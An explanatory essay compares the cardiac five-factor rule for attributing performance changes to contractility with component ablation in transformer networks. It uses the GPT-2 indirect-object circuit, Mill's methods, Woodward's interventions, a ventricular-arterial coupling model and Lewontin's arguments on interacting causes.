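# Holding other factors fixed: the five-factor rule for heart contractility and the ablation of neural network components

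## What are the five-factor rule and component ablation?

The five-factor rule is a rule of inference in cardiac physiology. It assumes that five factors determine how well the heart muscle performs: heart rate, conduction velocity, preload, afterload and contractility. If performance changes while the first four stay constant, the change must come from contractility, the muscle's own capacity to develop force and shorten. Component ablation is a method for studying artificial neural networks. A researcher removes or replaces the output of one part of a trained network, runs the network again, and attributes any change in the result to that part. Both are used to trace an effect to a single cause in a system where many parts act at once, and both rely on everything else staying the same.

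The encyclopedia article on myocardial contractility that gives the rule in this form adds that contractility generally does not change alone. For instance, sympathetic nerves make the heart beat both harder and faster. The article marks both the five-factor model and this caveat "citation needed" and names no source for either.

The idea behind the rule is better supported than its wording. Muir and Hamlin (2020), in *Myocardial Contractility*, reviewed the history of the term and found physiologists who define it as the heart's intrinsic ability, "at a fixed heart rate", to generate force and shorten independently of load. Another group they quote defines it as the tension and shortening speed of the muscle fibres "at a given preload and afterload". Solaro's *Regulation of Cardiac Contractility* (2011) similarly defines it as the heart's relative ability to eject blood at the prevailing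 afterload and preload. All these definitions require other factors to be held constant, though none mentions conduction velocity.

LITFL's *Determinants of Cardiac Output*, a set of exam notes for trainee doctors, goes further and defines contractility as the factors other than heart rate, preload and afterload that change performance. Under that definition the rule is close to a tautology, because almost any change that the listed factors don't explain counts as a change in contractility. The rule also tells a physician little about the muscle. Muir and Hamlin want the word to mean the chemical and mechanical processes that produce force and velocity whatever the muscle's load and length. The rule then depends on the factual assumption that the list of other factors is complete.

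Yang's *Determinants of Cardiac Performance*, a Tufts University syllabus, lists six determinants. It omits conduction velocity and adds "synergy of contraction", meaning how well the parts of the heart coordinate, and distensibility, the ease with which the relaxed ventricle stretches. The difference can matter when a ventricle stiffens. At the same filling pressure, a stiffer ventricle takes in less blood and so ejects less. A physician who gauges preload by filling pressure would find the rule's first four factors unchanged and would wrongly blame contractility. A physician who gauges it by volume would see that preload had dropped. Yang notes that authors disagree about which measure to use.

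Researchers disagree about whether to keep the term "contractility." Muir and Hamlin quote one cardiovascular scholar who suggested eliminating it from the literature. Solaro thinks a strict definition is inappropriate but keeps the word because it gives scientists and clinicians a shorthand.

### One heartbeat and its five factors

The left ventricle is the chamber that pumps blood to the body. Between contractions it relaxes and fills with blood from the left atrium, the smaller chamber above it. The atrium contracts at the end of filling to add a little more blood, and the volume in the ventricle at that moment is the end-diastolic volume. Then the ventricle contracts. For a short time both its valves are shut, so the pressure rises steeply while the volume stays the same. Once the pressure exceeds that in the aorta, the main artery, the aortic valve opens and blood flows out. The ventricle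 never empties completely, and the volume left at the end is the end-systolic volume. The valve closes, the muscle relaxes, and filling starts again once the pressure drops below that in the atrium.

Stroke volume is the amount of blood a ventricle ejects in one beat, or end-diastolic volume minus end-systolic volume. StatPearls' *Physiology, Stroke Volume* (2022) gives an average of 70 mL for a 70 kg man. Cardiac output is stroke volume multiplied by heart rate, so at 70 beats a minute it is just under five litres a minute. Muir and Hamlin recommend using "cardiac performance" to mean only this pumping of blood.

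Heart rate, the number of beats per minute, therefore enters the calculation directly. It also has an indirect effect, because a faster heart has less time to fill between beats and may eject less blood with each one.

Conduction velocity is the speed at which the electrical impulse that triggers each contraction travels through the heart. It affects pumping by changing when different parts of the heart contract. The impulse has to reach the ventricles shortly after the atria, so that the atria can finish filling them. Without this final filling, stroke volume falls by almost 25%, according to Yang. Within the ventricles, fast-conducting fibres spread the impulse so that the muscle cells contract together. If part of the wall contracts late, the heart pumps less efficiently, even though each cell may be as strong as before. According to *Normal and Abnormal Electrical Conduction*, a page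 of the teaching site Cardiovascular Physiology Concepts, sympathetic nerves speed up conduction both from the atria to the ventricles and within the ventricles.

Preload is the stretch of the heart muscle just before it contracts. Strictly, it is the length of the sarcomeres, the tiny contractile units inside the muscle cells. According to LITFL, measuring that length would require removing the heart and cutting it into tiny pieces, so clinicians usually use the end-diastolic volume instead. Up to a point, more stretch produces a stronger contraction, which is called the Frank–Starling law. Klabunde's *Effects of Preload, Afterload and Inotropy on Ventricular Pressure-Volume Loops* gives an example in which arterial pressure and contractility are held constant. A ventricle that ejects 75 mL ejects 100 mL when more blood flows in and 50 mL when less does. It contracts to the same end-systolic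 volume in all three cases, so the difference in the volume ejected comes entirely from the filling.

Afterload is the load the ventricle must overcome to eject blood. Aortic pressure is the usual rough measure, although the stress in the ventricle's wall is a stricter one. When afterload is higher, the muscle fibres shorten more slowly and the ventricle ejects less blood, leaving more inside.

The remaining factor, contractility, depends mainly on calcium inside the muscle cells. Raising it makes the ventricle empty further, whereas raising preload makes it fill more. Even a textbook example built to isolate contractility changes preload too. In *Cardiac Inotropy (Contractility)*, from Cardiovascular Physiology Concepts, a ventricle fills to 120 mL and empties to 50 mL. Contractility then rises while arterial pressure and heart rate stay constant, and the ventricle empties to 20 mL. Stroke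 volume rises from 70 to 90 mL rather than to 100 mL, because less blood is left over and the ventricle now fills only to 110 mL.

Performance is thus a poor guide to the state of the muscle unless someone checks the other factors. Bombardini (2005), in *Myocardial contractility in the echo lab*, describes how a heart with normal contractility can eject a low fraction of its blood when afterload is excessive, and how a weakened heart can eject a nearly normal fraction when afterload is low. The five-factor rule is meant to rule out such cases before anyone draws a conclusion about the muscle.

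### The parts of a transformer

The networks here are transformers, the design behind most current language models. A transformer takes in text as a sequence of tokens, which are words or pieces of words. It computes a score, called a logit, for how likely each token in its vocabulary is to come next, then converts the scores into probabilities. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) describes how a transformer computes logits from tokens, and much ablation work relies on that description.

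Each token position has its own list of numbers (768 in GPT-2 small, a language model that OpenAI released in 2019). Each list starts as an encoding of the token and its position. Each layer then reads from the lists and adds its output to them. This running sum is called the residual stream. At any depth, it is the initial encoding plus the output of every earlier layer, with no further processing.

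Two kinds of layer write to the stream. An attention layer consists of several attention heads working in parallel, twelve per layer in GPT-2 small. A head moves information between positions. It computes a weight for each position up to the current one, mixes the information at those positions according to the weights, and adds the result to the stream at the current position. Researchers say that a head "attends to" a token when it gives that token a large weight. An MLP (multilayer perceptron) layer consists of simple units called neurons and processes each position separately.

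If $x_i$ is the residual stream when it enters attention layer $i$, and $h_{i,j}$ is the function that head $j$ of that layer computes, the stream leaves the attention layer as

$$x_i + \sum_j h_{i,j}(x_i).$$

Each head adds a separate term to a sum, so a researcher can remove or replace one term without changing the other heads in the same layer. Later layers take the altered sum as input, so what they compute may change.

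Researchers ablate a component, such as a head, an MLP layer or a neuron, by replacing its output with zero, an average, or a value from another input. They then run the rest of the network and compare the result with that of the intact network.

In activation patching, a researcher runs the network on two prompts and copies a component's activation (the values it computed) from one run into the other. In *How to use and interpret activation patching*, Heimersheim and Nanda (2024) call copying from the corrupted prompt's run into the clean prompt's run "noising", and the reverse "denoising".

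Both techniques need a measure of how much the output has changed. For tasks with one right and one wrong answer, the usual measure is the logit difference, which is the model's score for the right answer minus its score for the wrong one. A difference of zero means the model gives the two answers equal probability.

### The indirect-object task

Much of the evidence about ablation comes from one small task. The prompt is an unfinished sentence like "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to". The correct next word is "Mary", the indirect object, so the task is called indirect object identification (IOI). Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022) chose it in *Interpretability in the Wild* because a simple procedure solves it: find the names in the sentence, discard the one that occurs twice, and output the other.

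GPT-2 small does this well. Across 100,000 prompts generated from 15 sentence templates, it scored the indirect object above the subject 99.3% of the time, with an average logit difference of 3.56. A difference of that size makes "Mary" about 35 times as probable as "John". Wang and colleagues traced most of this performance to a circuit, a subset of the network responsible for one behaviour. The circuit contains 26 of the model's 144 attention heads, which they sorted into seven groups.

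| Group | Heads | Role in the example sentence |
|---|---|---|
| Previous-token heads | 2 | At "went", record that the token before it was "John" |
| Duplicate-token heads | 3 | At the second "John", attend to the first one and record where it stood |
| Induction heads | 4 | At the second "John", attend to "went" by means of the previous-token heads' record, and so also signal that "John" is a repeat |
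| S-inhibition heads | 4 | At the final "to", attend to the second "John" and turn the name movers' attention away from the subject (the S in the name) |
| Name movers | 3 | At "to", attend to "Mary" and raise its logit |
| Negative name movers | 2 | At "to", attend to names as the name movers do, but lower the logit of the name they attend to |
| Backup name movers | 8 | Take over the copying of "Mary" when the name movers are out of action |

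The researchers found these groups by working backwards from the output. They first looked for heads that directly affected the logits, then for heads that influenced those heads, and so on. To do this, they used a variant of activation patching that changes a head's output only along chosen routes. At each stage, they also used other methods to check what the heads were doing. For example, the name movers' average attention weight on the indirect object was 0.59. In a separate test of copying, a name that went into one of these heads was among its five top-scoring outputs more than 95% of the time, compared with less than 20% for an average head.

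The earlier duplicate-token and induction heads mostly pass on the position of the first "John", and very little about the name itself. When Wang and colleagues patched in these heads' outputs from sentences with altered position information, the logit difference fell by almost as much as when they patched the S-inhibition heads. Patching in outputs from sentences with a different repeated name in the same position barely changed it. The purpose of the negative name movers is less clear, but Wang and colleagues speculate that they help the model hedge and so avoid large penalties when it is wrong.

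A test without ablation supports the main account of how the circuit works. If the circuit works by detecting the repeated name, then repeating both names should cause more errors. Wang and colleagues inserted a sentence that names Mary again, such as "Mary had a good day", between the part that introduces the two people and the part in which John gives something away. The model then ranked the wrong name above the right one 23% of the time, up from 0.7%. When the inserted sentence was about John instead, the rate was 0.4%, so the extra text alone did not cause the errors. They concede that someone could have thought of such examples without knowing the circuit.

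Researchers still test their methods on this circuit in 2026, although GPT-2 small, with 124 million parameters, was already tiny by the standards of 2022. Vaidvanathan, Arbour and colleagues (2026), in *The Curse of Multiple Mediators*, call the circuit the most common benchmark for methods that locate components, and the closest thing to ground truth in a realistic language model. They explain that people worked it out by hand and removed whole groups of heads as well as single ones, so researchers can check a new method's results against an independent answer. The toolkit paper *CircuitKIT* (2026) compares the heads that six automated algorithms select with the published groups. *Rethinking Circuit Evaluation* (2026) also uses those groups as its reference circuit.

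It is unclear how far the answer holds beyond this one network. In a first look at the larger GPT-2 medium, Wang and colleagues found that some of the heads with a direct effect on the output did not attend to the two names. *The price of knowing how a network computes* (November 2026) compared OpenAI's GPT-2 small with five models of the same design, which another group had trained with a single recipe and different random seeds. The smallest set of heads that met the paper's main threshold contained three heads in OpenAI's model and two in each of the others, so networks of the same design can divide the same task among their heads differently.

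### Elimination and intervention

The five-factor rule and ablation work in opposite directions. A physician who applies the rule starts with an effect, such as an unexplained drop in stroke volume from 70 mL to 55 mL. The physician measures heart rate, conduction, preload and afterload, finds them unchanged, and concludes that contractility has fallen, without having measured it. Because this conclusion is reached by elimination, it could be wrong if any of the four measurements is inaccurate or if the list of five factors leaves one out.

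A researcher who ablates a name mover head begins with the cause. She chooses the head, sets its output, runs the same prompt through the same network and measures how much the logit difference changes. She doesn't need to consider other explanations for the change, because she made the only alteration.

Physiologists can work in this direction too, so cardiology uses both kinds of inference. Klabunde's examples, in which one factor changes and the rest stay constant, describe what experimenters see under careful control. He warns that preload, afterload and contractility do not stay constant in an intact heart.

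A researcher who ablates a head learns how the output responds, but she usually wants to know how much the head contributes when the model runs intact. The two can differ. In the IOI circuit, the change in output can be much smaller than the head's contribution, because the backup name movers take over copying "Mary" once the heads that normally do it are gone.

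## When does holding other factors fixed identify a cause?

Attributing an effect to one factor because the others stayed fixed can require up to four conditions. The list of possible causes must be complete, and the other factors must actually have stayed fixed. If someone made a change, it must have altered only the intended factor. Saying how much each cause contributed also requires the causes' effects to be additive. The five-factor rule works by elimination, so it depends on a complete list and on the other factors staying fixed. Ablation depends on altering only the intended component.

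### Mill's two methods

In *A System of Logic* (1843), the English philosopher John Stuart Mill described the method of difference, in which an investigator compares two cases that are alike in every respect except one. If circumstances A, B and C produce results *a*, *b* and *c*, while B and C alone produce only *b* and *c*, then A is the cause of *a*, or an indispensable part of the cause that acts together with B or C. Ablation follows this pattern by comparing the intact network with the same network without one attention head. If the logit difference drops when the head is removed, the head was at least part of what produced the logit difference in the intact network.

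In the method of residues, the investigator subtracts the part of an effect that known causes explain and attributes the rest to the remaining cause. The five-factor rule is a simple version in which the other four factors haven't changed, so there is nothing to subtract and the investigator attributes the whole change in performance to contractility.

Mill considered this conclusion certain only if no other cause could have produced the remainder, and he thought nobody could ever be quite sure of that. Yang's list of determinants, for example, includes how well the parts of the heart coordinate. If coordination got worse for some reason other than slow conduction, a physician using the five-factor list would attribute the loss to weaker muscle. Mill therefore considered the evidence incomplete until someone produces the suspected cause artificially and tries it separately, or deduces its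 effect from known laws. A researcher who performs an ablation doesn't need such a list, because she made the only change herself.

Experiments also supply well-matched cases more reliably than nature does. The experimenter starts from a familiar state and changes one thing quickly, before anything else has time to change. In Mill's example, someone takes a bird from its cage and plunges it into carbonic acid gas (carbon dioxide). Nothing else that could suffocate the bird has had time to arise. The means of making the change may still have produced the effect, but Mill thought further experiments could generally settle whether they had.

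Mill was much less hopeful about medicine. If a physician gives a patient mercury and the patient recovers, comparing the patient before and after proves little, because other causes were also at work in between. Comparing two patients is no better. Mill doubted that two cases this complicated had ever been alike in all respects but one, and thought that nobody could recognise such a pair anyway.

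A researcher can create two cases that differ in only one factor by running a neural network twice on the same prompt, once with a component ablated. Her result applies only to the case she tested. As Mill stressed, one effect can have several possible causes, so an attention head that is necessary on one prompt may be unnecessary on another.

### Changing one factor and nothing else

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causation and Manipulability* uses a barometer to explain a more exact modern version of Mill's worry about the means of making a change. A low reading often comes before a storm because atmospheric pressure affects both, but moving the needle by hand doesn't bring on a storm. Even moving it by hand can mislead if the experimenter checks the atmospheric pressure first and sets the needle to match, because the readings will then still predict storms without causing them.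 Drug trials can mislead for a different reason, which is that the act of giving patients a useless drug can help them recover through the placebo effect.

The philosopher James Woodward ruled out such cases by setting four requirements that a change must meet to count as an intervention. Let $I$ be the intervention, $X$ the factor it changes and $Y$ the outcome.

- $I$ alone determines $X$, so the usual causes of $X$ no longer affect it.
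- $I$ does not affect $Y$ by any route that bypasses $X$.
- No cause of $I$ affects $Y$ by a route that bypasses $X$.
- $I$ leaves the other causes of $Y$ unchanged, except any that lie on the path from $I$ through $X$ to $Y$.

Electrical pacing of the heart comes close to meeting the first requirement. In *Left ventricular-arterial coupling relations in the normal human heart* (Starling, 1993), an electrode in the right atrium kept patients' heart rates constant while drugs changed other factors, so the patients' nerves no longer set the rate. Ablation meets the requirement fully, because the head's input does not affect the value that the researcher substitutes for its output.

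The exception in the last requirement matters in the textbook example of a rise in contractility, where the ventricle then filled to 110 mL instead of 120 mL. That drop in filling lies on the path from contractility to stroke volume, so the intervention on contractility is still clean even though preload did not stay fixed.

A physician who wants to know what happens to stroke volume when contractility rises should let filling respond, but to learn what contractility does by itself, she has to hold filling constant as well. A researcher who ablates a name mover head must likewise choose whether to let the backup name movers respond or hold them fixed. The five-factor rule doesn't allow this choice, and it gives a wrong answer if preload changed and the physician didn't notice.

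### Confounding, compensation and interaction

Confounding occurs when a common cause moves two factors together, so that an observer mistakes the effect of one for the effect of the other. Sympathetic nerves are one such cause, because they raise both heart rate and contractility during exercise. Solaro presents data from a healthy young man on an exercise bicycle whose cardiac output nearly tripled. His heart rate rose, and his ventricle emptied further with each beat. Attributing the whole increase to his faster heart rate would overstate its effect, because stronger contraction caused some of the increase.

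Compensation occurs when other factors respond to a change and offset part of its effect. The same man exercised again after taking propranolol, a drug that blocks sympathetic signals to the heart. His heart rate rose less than before, but his cardiac output still kept up with the workload because his ventricle filled more and ejected more blood per beat. Someone who looked only at cardiac output would wrongly conclude that the blocked signals had no effect.

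Two factors interact when the effect of one depends on the state of the other. A strong ventricle ejects more of any extra blood that flows into it than a weak one does. The benefit of extra filling therefore depends on contractility, even if neither has changed the other.

These problems call for different remedies. A clean intervention prevents confounding because it disconnects the factor from its usual causes, but it doesn't prevent compensation, which begins only after the intervention. Holding the responding factors constant prevents compensation, but the experimenter has to choose a level at which to hold them and, because of interaction, may get a different answer at each level. For this reason the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy article defines the effect of a change in $X$ relative to background circumstances, as the difference between the values $Y$ would take at two settings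 of $X$ in those circumstances.

### A rise in contractility that leaves stroke volume unchanged

A simple model of the heart gives numerical examples of compensation and interaction. It comes from Sunagawa and colleagues (1983), who described the ventricle and the arteries in the same units so that they could calculate how the two work together. The model has two equations for the pressure in the left ventricle at the end of contraction, $P_{es}$.

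The ventricle supplies the first equation:

$$P_{es} = E_{es}(ESV - V_0).$$

Here $ESV$ is the end-systolic volume, and $V_0$ is the volume at which the line reaches zero pressure. The slope $E_{es}$, or end-systolic elastance, is the index of contractility. When it is higher, the ventricle can empty to a smaller volume against the same pressure. Columbia University's *Mechanical Properties of the Heart I & II*, a teaching text, calls this relationship "reasonably linear" and reasonably independent of load.

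The arteries supply the second equation:

$$P_{es} = E_a \times SV.$$

$SV$ is stroke volume. $E_a$, the effective arterial elastance, is end-systolic pressure divided by $SV$ and represents afterload. Both elastances are in millimetres of mercury per millilitre (mmHg/mL).

With $EDV$ for the end-diastolic volume, $ESV = EDV - SV$. Substituting this into the first equation and setting the two pressures equal gives

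$$E_{es}(EDV - SV - V_0) = E_a \times SV,$$

and solving for stroke volume gives

$$SV = \frac{E_{es}(EDV - V_0)}{E_{es} + E_a}.$$

The ventricle therefore ejects a fraction $E_{es}/(E_{es}+E_a)$ of the blood it holds above $V_0$. The fraction depends on contractility and afterload, and the amount of blood above $V_0$ depends on preload.

Four calculations for an illustrative heart show what happens when contractility rises by half, when filling drops by 20 mL, and when both happen together. All four hold $E_a$ at 2 mmHg/mL and $V_0$ at 10 mL.

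| | $E_{es}$ (mmHg/mL) | $EDV$ (mL) | Stroke volume (mL) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 2 | 130 | 60 |
| Higher contractility | 3 | 130 | 72 |
| Less filling | 2 | 110 | 50 |
| Both | 3 | 110 | 60 |

With both changes, stroke volume is exactly what it was at the start, despite the 50% rise in contractility. A physician who looked only at stroke volume would have no reason to apply the five-factor rule. The rule lets us conclude that contractility has changed when performance changes and the other factors don't, but unchanged performance alone doesn't show that contractility is unchanged.

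The physician can just as easily make the opposite mistake. If filling drops by 20 mL and they miss it, stroke volume falls from 60 to 50 mL for no apparent reason, and they conclude by elimination that contractility has fallen. In this model, $E_{es}$ would have to fall from 2 to about 1.43 to produce the same loss, so the error in measuring preload would look like a loss of nearly 30% of contractility.

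The table also shows an interaction. Raising contractility adds 12 mL at the old preload but only 10 mL at the new one. The difference between these effects is

$$60 - 72 - 50 + 60 = -2 \text{ mL}.$$

If the effects had added, the two changes together would have given 62 mL, the baseline plus 12 minus 10. Mill described a purely additive case, in which two equal forces push a body in opposite directions and it stays at rest. Each force still has its full effect, although nobody can see it. The effects in the heart are nearly additive, but the result is 2 mL less than the expected 62 mL.

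The model is much simpler than a heart. Its pressure-volume relationship is linear, it omits conduction velocity, and each quantity can change while the others stay fixed. In a living heart, these quantities are biologically linked.

Starling's measurements suggest that the formula is still a fair description. In 22 of his patients, who had chest pain but normal coronary arteries, $E_{es}$ averaged 3.51 mmHg/mL, $E_a$ 2.32 mmHg/mL, $V_0$ 1 mL and end-diastolic volume 99 mL. With these averages, the formula gives a stroke volume of 59 mL, the same as the measured average. The match is not an independent test, because Starling calculated both elastances from the same pressures and volumes.

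The patients also compensated when the drug methoxamine increased the load on the ventricle, raising $E_a$ to 3.03 mmHg/mL. According to the formula, that alone would have reduced stroke volume to about 53 mL. But end-diastolic volume also rose, to 112 mL. With both changes, the formula gives about 60 mL, and the patients' stroke volume did not change significantly.

Seven other patients received dobutamine, a drug that strengthens contraction, and their results resemble the invisible rise in the table. Average $E_{es}$ rose from 2.71 to 4.93 mmHg/mL, but stroke volume fell from 68 to 61 mL. Filling had dropped from 114 to 97 mL and $E_a$ had risen from 2.02 to 2.92 mmHg/mL. The formula predicts that stroke volume would have risen to about 87 mL if only $E_{es}$ had changed. The group was small, and Starling does not mark the changes in $E_{es}$, filling or stroke volume as statistically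 significant, so the averages illustrate the problem but don't measure it reliably. He did find firmer evidence that contractility had increased, since the ventricle's volume at a fixed end-systolic pressure of 125 mmHg fell by 35%.

### Dividing the credit

To find how much of the baseline stroke volume of 60 mL is due to contractility and how much to preload, we could remove each in turn. If $E_{es}$ is zero, the ventricle ejects nothing, so all 60 mL seems to be due to contractility. If the ventricle fills only to $V_0$, it again ejects nothing, so all 60 mL seems to be due to preload too. The two contributions add up to 120 mL, twice the actual stroke volume.

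In *The analysis of variance and the analysis of causes* (2006, first published in 1974), the geneticist Richard Lewontin argued that when causes interact, the question of how much each one contributed has no answer. If two men each lay bricks to build a wall, counting the bricks gives a fair measure of what each contributed. But if one mixes the mortar and the other lays the bricks, comparing the volume of mortar with the volume of bricks would be absurd. Lewontin thought it equally absurd to say how many inches of a man's height came from his genes and how many from his environment.

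He distinguished this task from deciding which of two alternative causes produced a result, which is all the five-factor rule does. The rule identifies the factor that changed without requiring effects to be additive, as long as the other factors stayed fixed. If they changed and the physician tries to subtract their effects, additivity matters again. In the example, suppose she knows that the loss of filling lowers stroke volume by 10 mL at the original contractility. Stroke volume hasn't changed, so she attributes a 10 mL increase to contractility. That is correct at the new preload, but the same rise in contractility would have added 12 mL at the old one.

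In an ablation experiment, researchers can likewise establish that removing a head changed the output without assuming that the effects of different heads are additive. They need that assumption if they want to add up the effects of separate ablations or treat each effect as that head's share of the total.

Lewontin mainly criticized a common way around this difficulty. Scientists who can't divide a single result among its causes often divide the variation in a population instead, usually with the analysis of variance. They ask, for example, what proportion of the differences in height goes with differences in genes. He objected that this proportion depends on which genes and environments the population contains. Suppose one genetic type does better in the cold and another does better in the heat. If most of the population lives near the temperature where the two types do equally well, genes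 will seem to matter little. Moving everyone to the same hotter temperature could even increase the total variation, although it would remove all the differences in temperature.

He illustrated the problem with data on fruit flies. For many of the genetic types, the curves showing larval survival at three temperatures crossed, so no overall ranking of the types held at every temperature.

Later work has supported his criticism but still allows some comparison of causes. In *Causal efficacy and the analysis of variance*, Northcott (2006) reports wide agreement that it makes no sense to give genes or environment particular credit in a single case. He allows that one of them may be responsible for more of the variation in a population. In a later paper, he argues that the analysis of variance is a poor tool for measuring this and proposes an alternative.

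Lewontin's argument has one exception. If effects add perfectly, one factor makes the same difference whatever the state of the other, and the analysis of variance does describe how the causes work. But whether effects add can depend on the scale. In the heart example, raising contractility increases stroke volume by 20% at either preload, from 60 to 72 mL or from 50 to 60 mL. The interaction between contractility and preload therefore disappears when changes are measured in percentages or on a logarithmic scale.

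Changing the scale doesn't always remove an interaction. If $E_a$ is 4 mmHg/mL instead of 2, the same rise in contractility increases stroke volume by about 29%, from 40 to 51 mL, so contractility and afterload interact even when the change is measured as a percentage.

The interaction here is only 2 mL, but it can be larger under other conditions. Lewontin answered the defence that additivity is a good first approximation by arguing that such an approximation holds only near the point where it is made. He also warned that a small interaction in a narrow range of conditions is little evidence about a wider one. In the heart model, for example, if $E_{es}$ triples to 6 mmHg/mL and end-diastolic volume drops to 90 mL, stroke volume is again 60 mL. But the rise in contractility now adds 30 mL to stroke volume at the old preload and 20 mL at the new one, so the interaction has grown from 2 mL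 to 10 mL.

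## Why does contractility rarely change alone, and how is it isolated?

Sympathetic nerves are only one reason why contractility rarely changes alone. Heart rate and afterload also affect it directly, and a change in contractility alters how much the ventricle fills before the next beat. To study contractility by itself, physiologists have designed experiments that remove these links one at a time. They have also sought a measure of contractility that stays the same when preload and afterload change.

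### Nerves and heart rate

Sympathetic nerves increase contractility by releasing noradrenaline, which binds to receptors on the heart's muscle cells and makes their calcium channels open more readily. More calcium enters with each beat, so the muscle contracts harder. The same nerves also make the heart's natural pacemaker fire faster. *The Heart Is a Smart Pump* (Chen-Izu, Banyasz and colleagues, 2025) contrasts this outside control, which changes rate and force together, with the heart's own adjustments to load, which change force but not rate.

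A faster heart rate also strengthens contraction without nerve stimulation. Henry Bowditch described this in 1871, and physiologists call it the Bowditch effect. In *Myocardial contractility in the echo lab*, Bombardini explains that some calcium enters the cell with every beat and accumulates when the beats come closer together. In humans, force rises as the rate goes from 60 to about 180 beats a minute, then declines. The rise takes a few seconds, whereas the extra boost from sympathetic stimulation takes 30 to 40 seconds. In failing hearts, a faster rate can weaken contraction instead.

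During exercise, nerves strengthen contraction both directly and by speeding up the heart. A drug that blocks the nerves doesn't stop a faster rate from strengthening contraction, so an experimenter also has to control the heart rate.

### Afterload and the Anrep effect

When afterload suddenly rises, the blood that the ventricle fails to eject adds to the next filling, so preload rises too. Chen-Izu and colleagues describe an experiment in which researchers narrowed an animal's aorta. One minute later, the end-diastolic volume had increased and the stretched muscle was producing a higher pressure. After 30 minutes, the volume had almost returned to its starting value, but the pressure was still as high as it had been at one minute. Since stretch could no longer explain the extra force, Chen-Izu and colleagues attribute it to the Anrep effect, a rise in contractility in response to higher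 afterload, which Gleb von Anrep first described in 1912.

Researchers disagree about how fast this effect is and which response should have the name. Chen-Izu and colleagues hold that it develops over minutes and requires more calcium in each beat. The review *Regulation of myocardial contraction as revealed by intracellular Ca2+ measurements using aequorin* supports this view with an experiment on heart muscle tissue. When researchers lengthened the muscle, force rose immediately while calcium stayed the same, and then both rose slowly together over several minutes.

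Reil, Reil and colleagues (2020), in *CaMKII activity contributes to homeometric autoregulation of the heart*, describe a much faster effect that doesn't depend on stretch. They raised the afterload of isolated mouse hearts from 60 to 100 mmHg while filling and heart rate stayed constant. Stroke volume dropped, then recovered within seconds as contractility rose. Contractility rose less in mice that lacked CaMKII, an enzyme that modifies contractile proteins. Reil and colleagues consider the slow response to stretch to have a different mechanism.

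*Exploring the Connection Between Relaxed Myosin States and the Anrep Effect* (Sequeira, Maack and colleagues, 2024) links the fast response to myosin, the protein whose "heads" pull on neighbouring filaments to shorten the muscle. Many of these heads are inactive at any moment. On this account, higher tension in the ventricle's wall first makes some of them available. If the load persists, CaMKII helps to strengthen and prolong their pull. According to Muir and Hamlin, only 10–30% of the heads bind strongly during a contraction, so the reserve is large.

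The Anrep effect may also last for years in some patients. Reil, Sequeira and colleagues (2025), in *Investigating the Anrep Effect in Hypertrophic Obstructive Cardiomyopathy With Invasive Pressure-Volume Analysis*, studied 14 people in whom a thickened heart wall obstructed blood flow out of the left ventricle. Doctors injected alcohol into a small artery to destroy part of that wall and widen the outlet. Within ten minutes, the median $E_a$ (afterload) had fallen from 2.5 to 1.9 mmHg/mL and the median $E_{es}$ (contractility) from 2.0 to 1.5 mmHg/mL. Heart rate and stroke volume hardly changed.

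Reil and colleagues conclude that the obstruction had been keeping contractility high. But the alcohol also killed heart muscle, which could lower $E_{es}$ regardless of afterload. A comparison group with the same injury and no relief from the obstruction would help separate the two explanations, but the researchers excluded the two patients whose resting afterload had not fallen enough. The mouse experiment is therefore better evidence that afterload itself raises contractility.

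### Preload and the contractile machinery

Definitions of contractility are meant to exclude the extra force that comes from stretch, but stretch works partly by changing the same proteins that determine contractility.

An older explanation of the Frank–Starling law involves only geometry. Each sarcomere contains thick filaments of the protein myosin and thin filaments of the protein actin. Stretching a short sarcomere improves the overlap between the filaments, so more myosin heads can attach to actin. Chen-Izu and colleagues point out that this can't explain the effect at longer lengths, because stretching a sarcomere beyond the best overlap leaves fewer heads within reach of actin.

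Stretch also makes the filaments more sensitive to calcium, so the same amount of calcium produces more force. Researchers call this effect length-dependent activation. They have observed it in whole hearts, single cells and single filaments, which suggests that it originates in the filaments themselves.

How stretch increases this sensitivity is still unclear. One theory is that a stretched cell becomes thinner, which pushes the filaments closer together and helps the heads attach. Konhilas and colleagues tested this by squeezing the filaments together without stretching them, and found no increase in sensitivity. Other researchers doubted that the muscle used in this test, which had no cell membranes, was reliable enough to settle the matter. Another theory involves titin, a large elastic protein that may affect either the spacing between filaments or the sensitivity.

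Some drugs strengthen contraction by making the filaments more sensitive to calcium, and stretch has a similar effect. Physiologists would count the drug's effect as a rise in contractility but the effect of stretch as a result of preload. The five-factor list therefore classifies changes partly by their cause, so similar changes in the muscle can belong to different factors.

Stretch and calcium also interact. Chen-Izu and colleagues noticed that during the slow response to higher load, force often rises a lot while calcium rises only a little. They propose that stretched filaments amplify the effect of the extra calcium. If so, dividing the gain in force between preload and contractility would have the same problem as dividing stroke volume between them.

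Afterload can also act on contractility through preload. *The Anrep effect* (1988) traced a slow rise in contractility after an increase in afterload mainly to the muscle being longer, on average, between contractions. An experimenter who kept the muscle from lengthening would therefore prevent much of that slow rise, but Reil and colleagues' fast response would remain.

### Does a stronger heart fill more or less?

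Most of the evidence suggests that higher contractility lowers preload, although the encyclopedia article that gives the five-factor rule states that it tends to increase stroke volume and therefore preload. The textbook ventricle and the ventricles of Starling's patients on dobutamine both filled less when contractility rose. In the experiment with the narrowed aorta, end-diastolic volume came back down as contraction grew stronger. In Reil and colleagues' patients, contraction weakened and the median end-diastolic volume rose from 96 to 109 mL, although their ventricles had also become easier to fill.

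One reason is that a stronger ventricle leaves less blood behind after each beat. The extra blood it ejects returns to the heart, but the total amount of blood in the body stays the same, so pumping more into the arteries leaves less in the veins that supply the heart.

Preload and contractility can still rise together. During exercise, for instance, sympathetic nerves increase contractility and also tighten the veins, which pushes more blood towards the heart. Preload then rises because the veins tighten, not because the heart contracts more strongly. The article's claim is therefore misleading as a general rule.

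### Fixing the other factors

Physiologists have a separate technique for almost every one of these links. Cutting the heart's nerves, or blocking them with a drug, stops reflexes from changing its rate and strength. Pacing can then set the heart rate. In a right-heart bypass, a pump replaces the right ventricle and sends blood to the lungs at a steady rate, so the left ventricle's inflow no longer depends on how well the heart pumps. To lower preload, experimenters can briefly squeeze shut the venae cavae, the large veins that return blood to the heart. The ventricle then fills less with each beat, and they take their measurements before reflexes respond.

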